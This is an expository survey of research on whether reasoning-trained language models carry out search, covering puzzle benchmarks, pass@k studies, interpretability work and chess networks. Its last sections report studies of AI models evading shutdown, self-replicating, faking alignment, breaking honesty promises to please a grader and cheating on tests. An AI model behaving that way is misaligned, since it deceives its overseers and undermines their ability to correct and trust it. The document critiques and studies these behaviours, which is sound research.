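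Most of the catalogue consists of examples, which show that these errors happen but not how often. The researchers did measure one task, listing every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements. As the number of orderings grew, all six models found a smaller share of them, and that share fell faster for the smaller models. This is good evidence that the models don't search exhaustively, but weaker evidence about problems like the Game of 24, where one solution is enough.

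DeepSeek-R1 also repeats itself when nobody imposes a format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a typical trace as a restatement of the problem, a long first attempt that reaches an answer, and a series of reconsiderations that often begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Some of these try a new approach. Others go back over an assumption the model has already checked, which the researchers call rumination. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the task is to find the total. R1 worked out 3, then went back to the meaning of "half that much" several times without changing its answer. On a harder problem, about seating eight people at a round table with three of them together, R1 reached the correct answer, 720, on its first attempt. It then got 240 by another method, and by its twentieth cycle it was considering 480.

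The researchers measured rumination by how often R1 repeated the same sequence of five words. R1 repeated itself more on harder problems, and there was some evidence that it did so more in traces that ended in wrong answers. They also sampled 50 traces for each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Accuracy tended to rise with length up to a point that varied between problems, and then to fall. In some long traces R1 never found a workable approach, and in others it found the right answer and then rejected it while checking. This doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors, since a model also writes more when it is failing to solve a problem.

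Rechecking a rejected option can help if the first check was unreliable, but R1 often repeated the same check. Much of its extra text therefore adds little to a search, though the new approaches it tries are real alternatives. Not all reasoning models ruminate. In a later comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 did, but gpt-oss reasoned very differently.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

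*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, argued that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving ability. It tested models including o3-mini, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks.

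On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early in its trace and then explored wrong ones. On the hardest, it tended to settle on an early mistake. Giving the models a solution procedure did not help.

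The first objection was that the models had run out of tokens. The corrected estimate in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is 10 tokens per move for the Tower of Hanoi, so listing the 255 moves for eight disks once takes about 2,550 tokens. Claude was already failing at eight disks with a limit of 64,000 tokens. That limit would matter only if the model rewrote the growing list at every step, which would take about 325,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a repeat of the test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No attempt reached the limit, so running out of tokens was not the main problem.

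*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) correctly pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong on river puzzles that cannot be solved. Under the rules, a boat that holds three cannot carry more than five pairs across, and Apple had tested larger groups. In an appendix to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple's researchers limited that analysis to fewer than six pairs. They kept their main conclusion, noting that models failed sooner at swapping checkers than at the Tower of Hanoi, even though swapping checkers takes fewer moves.

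The Tower of Hanoi has a well-known procedure, and a solver who knows it doesn't need to search, only to avoid mistakes. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete the 31 moves for five disks in 73% of attempts, but the 255 moves for eight disks in only 8%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy on a relabelled version of the puzzle fell along the kind of curve that small, accumulating errors would produce. If such errors explain the collapse, failure at eight disks shows unreliable execution and is little evidence for or against search.

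The limit that Apple found has moved as models have improved. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models on nine puzzles with rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro usually reached the fifth or sixth level, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third on the more demanding puzzles. OpenAI has since released stronger models. Models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi. They failed earlier on puzzles with many constraints or many options at each step, such as graph colouring and Rubik's Cube, where search matters most and a fixed procedure helps least.

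### Traces with no connection to the problem

A trace might help a model without its content mattering. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this by training small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of an A\* search and the correct path. A\* is a standard algorithm that always continues from the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. Because A\* records follow strict rules, a program could check every line of a model's trace.

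A model trained only on mazes and paths solved 10.0% of new mazes, while one also trained on search records solved 79.9%. The researchers then paired each training maze with the search record from a different maze. The model trained on these swapped records wrote records unrelated to the maze it was given, and it solved 83.3%. On cave-like mazes with loops, a model trained on correct records solved 56.2%, and another trained on swapped records solved 89.1%.

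Further training that rewarded answers, with the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, improved accuracy but made the written search less valid. The cave model trained on correct records went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that followed a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

One possible explanation is that every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, where it could work out the path without using the text it writes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than its meaning, since models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped records did worse than models trained on either kind alone. Their result also weakens some evidence for learned search. For example, part of the gain from training on written searches in Countdown could have come from the text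 being longer.

In the same experiments, however, the model trained on correct records wrote a valid record for 97.7% of the ordinary mazes it solved, even though a single wrong line among thousands of tokens was enough to fail the check. A separate model, trained on fewer mazes, was tested on mazes that needed longer searches than any it had trained on, and only 51.8% of its correct answers came with a valid record. Small models can evidently carry out a written search almost perfectly on familiar problems and still make mistakes in the search on harder ones.

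*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues generally against reading traces as reasoning. In one experiment it cites, existing language models answered questions better after learning from examples with incorrect intermediate steps than from examples with correct ones. In another, people who saw a model's trace became more likely to accept its wrong answers. The paper also dismisses the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, arguing that the model has no internal state for an insight to change and that the input to its next pass differs only by one added token.

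This last argument is weak, because the added token becomes input to every later pass, and Wolf and colleagues' test with the word "Wait" showed that a single token can greatly affect what follows. The rest of the paper's argument is more careful than its title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, and deny only that a reader can rely on this. They also leave open how the tokens help the model.

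The strongest evidence against this view comes from experiments that edit the traces of large models. In four-in-a-row, deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changed which move the model made. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* examines two gpt-oss models that solved about 95% of a set of puzzles adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. It identifies six common patterns in their traces, including systematic search and reasoning by analogy. Correcting a mistaken self-check, or corrupting a correct one, changed the accuracy of the final answer. Models like these learned from ordinary text, where "this doesn't work" usually comes before a change of plan. A model trained on swapped records, by contrast, has learned that the record contains no information about its maze. The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. Some large models use the content of their traces, though a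 model can also benefit from text whose content it ignores.

### From written options to a decision

A reader can tell from a trace that a model produced alternatives and, if a program can check them, that it judged them correctly. The trace records a search only if those judgements also determine the model's choice, which takes an experiment to show. The edited self-checks come closest to showing this, because when the researchers changed a judgement, the answer changed too. Outsiders can't repeat this on models whose developers publish only summaries of the reasoning. A model could also search inside its layers without writing any alternatives in the trace.

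Four-in-a-row is also relevant to search over outcomes, because a player has to choose each move based on its consequences. The models wrote predictions of their opponents' moves, but beyond immediate threats, those predictions had little detectable influence on the moves they chose. If this were true of reasoning models in general, longer traces could contain more predicted consequences without making the models any more consequentialist. But training on long tasks with tools could teach a model to use its predictions.

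## What reasoning training changes inside the model

Editing a finished trace can show whether a model uses what it wrote, but not how it learned to write that way. Reinforcement learning might teach the model a procedure that the base model lacked, or it might reinforce one that the base model already used occasionally. Researchers first studied this question by looking at outputs, giving base models many more attempts.

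### Many attempts by the base model

To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, researchers draw n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. If a model's true success rate on a problem is p, the estimate averages 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time therefore reaches 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% at k = 100.

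Pass@k measures reliability when k = 1 and, when k is large, whether a model can solve a problem at all. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, mostly on mathematics. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

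A model can reach the right number through a wrong derivation, and more attempts make this more likely. The researchers therefore read the base model's traces for AIME problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. Five of the six clear cases included at least one valid derivation. The same crossover appeared on programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes every test. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model's correct traces tended to be long and to include reflection, so the model could already reason this way before any reinforcement learning.

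Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model sample its good solutions more efficiently and doesn't teach it new reasoning. As further evidence, they showed that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's traces, raised the whole pass@k curve.

### Longer training

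Others replied that these training runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve even with the most attempts tested.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then tested both models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. Four of its authors had also worked on ProRL. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time at the first attempt and its starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. Across 3,404 questions of many kinds, a second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. On three types of puzzle, the first version stayed ahead of the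 starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested.

Longer training can therefore extend the range of problems a model solves, but in this comparison the model lost more problems than it gained. The starting model had been distilled from R1, so the test measures what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already learned from long reasoning traces.

Coverage seemed to grow in a small model. Bangera and Gupta followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 saved stages of RLVR on school arithmetic (*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, 2026). Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. But they measured pass@256 on only 128 problems, so the gain is about three problems. Wu and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 1,547 maths problems and found that it gained coverage of 83 problems and lost it on 104.

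In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around RLVR's inability to learn from a group of attempts that all fail. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas came from the teacher, which fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, but reinforcement learning needed very few examples to build on.

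### Better steps and longer problems

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making a model more reliable at single steps can amount to discovery on long problems. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right with probability 0.3, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.0024. Raising the probability per step to 0.7 gives 0.7⁵ = 0.168. Training has added no new kind of step, but the model now succeeds in about one of every six attempts at a problem that looked impossible.

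To test this, they invented four systems of symbolic arithmetic, trained models by RLVR only on single operations, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the tasks that the base models never solved in 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. They solved these newly solvable tasks about 60% of the time on average. The models got worse at some skills they already had.

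Zero successes in 128 attempts is weak evidence of inability. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 99% chance in 2,048. The evidence is even weaker for longer problems. Over 20 steps, a success rate of 0.3 per step gives one success in about 29 billion attempts, and a rate of 0.7 gives one in about 1,250. No one could sample the base model enough to find a success at the lower rate, so saying that it "already had" the solution would mean very little.

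The calculation assumes that one wrong step makes the whole attempt fail. A model that catches and redoes wrong steps has a higher effective success rate per step, so learning to check is one way training could raise that rate.

Other experiments suggest that good steps don't always combine. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate maths skills often passed 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. In most settings, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a different strategy from those in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on single skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills. Wang and colleagues' models did better, perhaps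 because the chains they used apply operations in a given order, so a model never has to work out which skill comes next.

Choosing the next step is a large part of search, and models can learn some of it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies the number puzzle Countdown and represents each solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than the training puzzles had, and wrote solutions with tree shapes absent from training. They remained weak on some deep, lopsided trees.

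Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model had learned before reinforcement learning began. Their problems used arithmetic with 11 numbers, represented by arbitrary symbols. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting value. They taught copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to work forwards, to work backwards, or to use either method at random, and then trained each copy by reinforcement learning on longer problems.

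The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only copy at about 50%, while the copy with both methods passed 95%. Most of its improvement came from learning to use the forward method on the first type of problem and the backward method on the second, and the rest from carrying out each method more accurately. The researchers suggest that the surge of "wait" in R1-Zero may have a similar explanation, with the model learning through training to use an existing habit of reconsidering on problems where it helped. No new method appeared in their runs, but these lasted at most 1,000 steps with a small model, so the researchers can't rule out that new methods emerge in larger runs.

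### Changes in the activations

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate while processing text. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each tending to respond to one recognisable kind of text. They fitted a single set of features to a 1.5-billion-parameter model before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that they could follow each feature through training.

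The changes were small and concentrated in the late layers. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the symbols that mark an answer. When the researchers added the strengthened features to the base model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the fully trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. Their headline estimate that these features recover about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore mostly reflects better formatting.

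Training for another 2,000 steps did improve the reasoning, raising format-independent accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic, since removing them did great damage. But adding them to the base model recovered little of the gain. The researchers concluded that reasoning depends on a computation that the model sustains over many tokens, which a fixed addition to the activations can't supply.

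Bangera and Gupta tested whether training makes a model better at registering its own mistakes. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 stages of training, with no clear trend. Another probe, trained to tell early stages from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but barely above chance during the reasoning. The error signal that later search would build on was evidently present early and did not improve. But accuracy rose by only 3.3 points in this run, so there was little improvement for any internal change to explain.

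*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the clearest claim that training creates something new in the model. It identifies 13 features that have no measurable link to reasoning in the first stages of RLVR but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as behaviours that training built from scratch. The features could instead have existed before training and taken on a new role during it, as seems to have happened with backtracking.

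### Adding a direction for backtracking

Researchers steer a model by adding a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength α, to its activations h at some layer, so that later layers receive h + αv. If this changes a specific behaviour, the direction v has some causal connection with it.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for such a direction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and in the distilled version, which DeepSeek trained to copy R1. They collected 300 traces from the distilled version, had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked, and ran the same text through both models. To get their vector, they took the average activation roughly 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking and subtracted the average over the full traces.

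A vector calculated entirely from the base model's activations reliably made the distilled model backtrack when the researchers added it at the tenth layer. It worked about as well as a vector from the distilled model itself, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Its effect went beyond raising the probability of the word "wait". But neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already contained a signal that distinguishes the moments before backtracking, and training connected that signal to backtracking itself. The direction was also active in many places where the distilled model did not backtrack, so it can be only part of the mechanism. The result also comes from only one pair of models.

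In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models to reason better, with help from the trained reasoning models. They used each reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 categories of behaviour, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector to push the base model toward that behaviour.

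They then ran both models on the same text. Where the models predicted the same next token, the program wrote it. Where they disagreed, the program used the reasoning model's activations to select a category and added that category's vector to the base model, which then chose the token. In the pairs where reinforcement learning alone had produced the reasoning model, the program added a vector for only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

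With this help, the base models closed an average of 76% of the accuracy gap with the reasoning models on three sets of maths problems. For example, a 32-billion-parameter base model improved from 61.1% to 81.8% on one set, where the reasoning model scored 95.8%. Choosing categories at random cut the average recovery to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs tested, and random vectors made the base models less accurate than they were without help. The gain therefore depended on both the behaviour and its timing.

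For distilled models, the same method recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues take this to mean that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation gives it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply capture distilled models less well. For QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, the method recovered about 20%. Developers often combine the two, as DeepSeek did for R1, so the result for pure reinforcement learning may not hold for many models in use.

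The "when" in the paper's title includes decisions that determine how well a model searches. A model that can check a step and start again has the parts of a search, but it will search badly if it checks at the wrong moments or abandons good lines of reasoning. In these experiments, the reasoning model made all those decisions for the base model. The researchers also limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for the long searches that reasoning models write on hard problems.

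### Revision without written words

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats the same four layers instead of writing a trace. Huginn's developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so its final layers can turn the activations into an answer after any repetition. The researchers could therefore record which answer the model favoured after each of 30 repetitions.

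The researchers gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options, each in 25 orders. One question asked how biologists classify starfish. The model first spread its probability over the options, then leaned toward "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". The researchers counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three repetitions and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases.

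In 72% of the reversals in the study, the option the model abandoned was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question, such as "fish" for a question about starfish. The researchers compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their categories cover only the three wrong answers, so chance would be 33%. The 72% is far above both. Only 52% of reversals ended on the correct answer.

Cases with a reversal were 34% more accurate than cases without one, and the model took 54% more repetitions to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. This suggests that the model rejects a superficial match after further work, but the question supplied all four options, and the researchers did not prevent any reversals to see whether accuracy would fall. A gradual build-up of evidence for each option would also change which option leads, without a separate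 step in which the model tests its first answer and rejects it.

### What chess networks can and cannot show

Chess is a useful comparison because everyone agrees what search looks like there. The DeepMind study *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* trained a network of 270 million parameters on 10 million games, with Stockfish's estimate of the value of each legal move. To play, the network estimates those values for the current position, and a program picks the move with the highest value without playing out any replies. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people and solved difficult puzzles. Someone who saw only its moves would probably conclude that it was calculating many moves ahead.

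A network can also look ahead within a single pass. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network represents each square of the board separately, so they could alter its activations one square at a time. In selected positions, altering the square a piece would move to two turns later disrupted the network's choice of immediate move unusually strongly. In positions with a single clear best line, a probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one, though it could do so by following one promising line without comparing several.

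Both networks play strong chess in a single pass, but their ratings don't show how. The DeepMind network may also look ahead, or it may recognise an enormous number of patterns. A reasoning model's answers don't show whether it searches either, because on any fixed set of problems a rich enough collection of learned responses can give the same answers as a search. To tell the two apart, researchers have to interfere with the intermediate results, as Jenner and colleagues did with squares, or test the system on problems that need a much deeper search than any it was trained on.

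### Habits that carry out a search

The studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning, at the scales they tested, reuses what the base model had. A reasoning model may still be searching, because whether a procedure counts as search depends on what it does, not where it came from. Every search program follows instructions that someone fixed in advance. A chess engine uses the same rules in each game, but it is searching because it works out the options and their scores afresh for each position.

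A reasoning model could do the same with habits. In the Game of 24, it could have one habit of proposing an operation, another of comparing the result with the target, and a third of trying something else after a failure. None of these habits contains the solution, but a model that used them in turn would carry out an online search.

When a model's checks make no difference to its answer, they are habit rather than search. The deeper lines of play that models wrote out in four-in-a-row seemed largely to be of this kind. The same model can both search and follow habit, even within a single trace.

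The reuse of old abilities gives some support to Byrnes's view that later training mostly promotes patterns from pretraining. But nearly all of this evidence comes from short training runs on models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Much larger systems have since proved theorems that were not in any training data. A small change in when a model checks and revises its work can also have large effects, because the model applies it thousands of times in one answer.

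## Experiments on whether reasoning training makes models pursue instrumental goals

If the pessimists' argument is right, rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks should make it more inclined to pursue instrumental goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Researchers can check this by giving the same test to models with different amounts of this training. The results so far conflict, partly because the tests measure different things.

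### Reasoning models on InstrumentalEval

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. It has 76 written scenarios in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one scenario, the model manages a small project for a boss who cares only about results and may replace the model. A team member falls ill on the first day, and the model has to write that day's report. A second language model, the judge, decides whether each response shows the behaviour being tested. The instrumental rate is the share of responses judged to show it.

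Yufei He and colleagues compared reasoning models such as o1 with models trained mainly on human ratings. The reasoning models pursued instrumental goals consistently more often. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

This fits the pessimists' prediction, but the models differed in more than their training method. A reading group's review, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer and Instrumental Goals* (2025), points out that the researchers trained no models themselves and rarely compared a reasoning model with its predecessor. It is unclear whether o1 derives from GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no counterpart. The review accepts only one pair, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but even those two differ in more than reinforcement learning, since R1 also learned from written examples.

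The scenarios can also be leading. In one, the model is asked to protect a climate conference from sceptics who plan to attend, and is invited to include steps that people might not notice. A model that proposes covert steps may just be following the prompt.

### One model followed through its training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided most of these problems by testing a single model at 16 points in its training. OLMo-3-7B-Think is a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published saved versions from every stage. It first learned to copy worked examples (supervised training), then to favour the better of two answers (preference training), and finally went through RLVR. Each version responded to the same 76 scenarios. GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

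| Stage | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RLVR step 50 | 38.2% | 28–50% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| RLVR step 450 | 35.5% | 25–46% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9–25% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as a rise during preference training and early RLVR, followed by a fall. The evidence that RLVR contributed to the rise is weak. The rate was already 38.2% when RLVR began, and it averaged 38.0% over the nine versions from step 50 to step 450. It was highest at step 200, but the highest of 16 noisy measurements usually overstates the true rate, and 25 steps earlier the rate was only 34.2%. Preference training seems to account for the rise. RLVR then lowered the rate by 26 points from its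 level when RLVR began, twice the 13-point drop that the paper tests, which is measured from supervised training.

That smaller drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Between supervised training and the end of RLVR, the model stopped giving instrumental responses in 13 scenarios and started giving them in 3. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for its two tests of the drop, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. The mismatch is careless, but all four are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

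The researchers also tested a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its rate fell from 35.5% after supervised training to 22.4% after RLVR. They did not test the stages in between, so the results don't show whether the larger model's rate also rose first.

The judging is a bigger worry. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of them on average. Agreement was lowest at step 200 and highest at the end, which Alparslan and colleagues take as a sign that the final responses were easier to classify. A simpler explanation is that Gemini labelled almost no responses instrumental at any stage. If it had labelled none, it would have agreed with GPT-4o only on the responses GPT-4o also labelled non-instrumental, so agreement would equal 100% minus GPT-4o's instrumental rate. That works out at 75% after supervised training, 54% at step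 200 and 88% at the end, and the published agreement figures are 75%, 55% and 88%. The finding that the instrumental rate fell therefore seems to depend on GPT-4o's judgement alone.

### What a falling rate can mean

The test capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so many responses may have ended before the model settled on a plan. If RLVR lengthened the traces, as it did in DeepSeek's training, later versions would have got less far within the limit. The rate could then have fallen even if the model's inclinations had not changed. Counting the responses that reached the limit would help settle this.

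The wording of the scenarios is a less likely explanation, because every version was tested on the same scenarios. Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 of the 76 scenarios as harmful in tone, and found that tone and two other features of the wording together explained about 15% of the variation in scores.

If the fall is real, long training on maths problems might have kept the model focused on the task, because a program that checks answers gives no direct reward for gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The training might also have made instrumental plans less likely to appear in the text while leaving the model just as able to form them. The scenarios about strategically appearing aligned are especially hard to interpret, because a model that had become better at appearing aligned would also score lower.

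Even so, the result counts against the simple prediction that more RLVR steadily produces more instrumental reasoning. Byrnes expected RLVR to make models more treacherous, but on this test a model looked better near the end of RLVR than at the start. However, his claim is about what a model would do if it had a good opportunity, and a written scenario doesn't give it one.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

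In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's actions depend on what it expects a grader to reward. The researchers are from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to identify because, when the grader rewards what users want, it behaves exactly like a model that serves its users.

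Telling a model in the prompt that the grader and users disagree doesn't work well as a way to detect reward-seeking. Some models recognised the setup as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so a reward-seeking model can look loyal to users.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. These described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader favours one style of Python code and users favour another. The documents covered only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond, so they gave the model no such behaviour to imitate.

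Two copies of the model learned opposite versions of this world. Let f be a behaviour and ¬f its alternative, G the grader and D the other party. R(G_f, D_¬f) is then the rate of f in the copy that learned that the grader prefers f and the other party prefers ¬f. The measure is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

A model that writes for-loops out of habit will write them equally often in both copies, so its gap will be zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference.

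The method worked only when the documents described two parties with opposed preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models attributed it to other parties too. For example, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, and inferred that the leadership must want it too. With two opposed parties, the method was tested on short Python tasks and correctly identified which party each of three models favoured. The researchers had trained these models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

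Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest and can finish its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
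|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion instead of honesty roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by 68 in the late one.

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Nearly all of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest regardless of what it learned about the grader.

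The coding styles avoid that complication, since the choice between single and double quotation marks has no moral stakes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Gaps between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, but they should have widened too if later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. Cheating seems to be associated with the same tendency. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

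This design gives more direct evidence about search over outcomes than InstrumentalEval does. A model that scores actions by their predicted effects should choose differently when a prediction changes, even if the prompt stays the same. Højmark and colleagues changed the prediction and observed what the model chose. InstrumentalEval measures what a model writes about a scenario, and that writing could come from stories about AI in its training text.

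However, the experiment does not show that the model compares options. The model could have learned a heuristic, "do what the grader likes", that takes the grader's preference as its input. The outcome is also only the score on the current task, which the model can pursue without planning beyond that task.

The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not replicate the effect.

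### How a trait can spread without reward

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that might help explain such differences. It describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait here is any measurable property of an attempt, such as whether the model reasons about its grader.

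The basic mathematics is short. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work it out as follows. Let s be 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average E[s] is how common the trait is. Let ω be the probability of an attempt after a training update divided by its probability before. The new average of s is then E[ωs]. Because probabilities always add up to 1, E[ω] = 1, and the change in how common the trait is comes to

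ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω] E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait becomes more common when training makes the attempts that show it more likely, even if the trait isn't part of the reward criteria.

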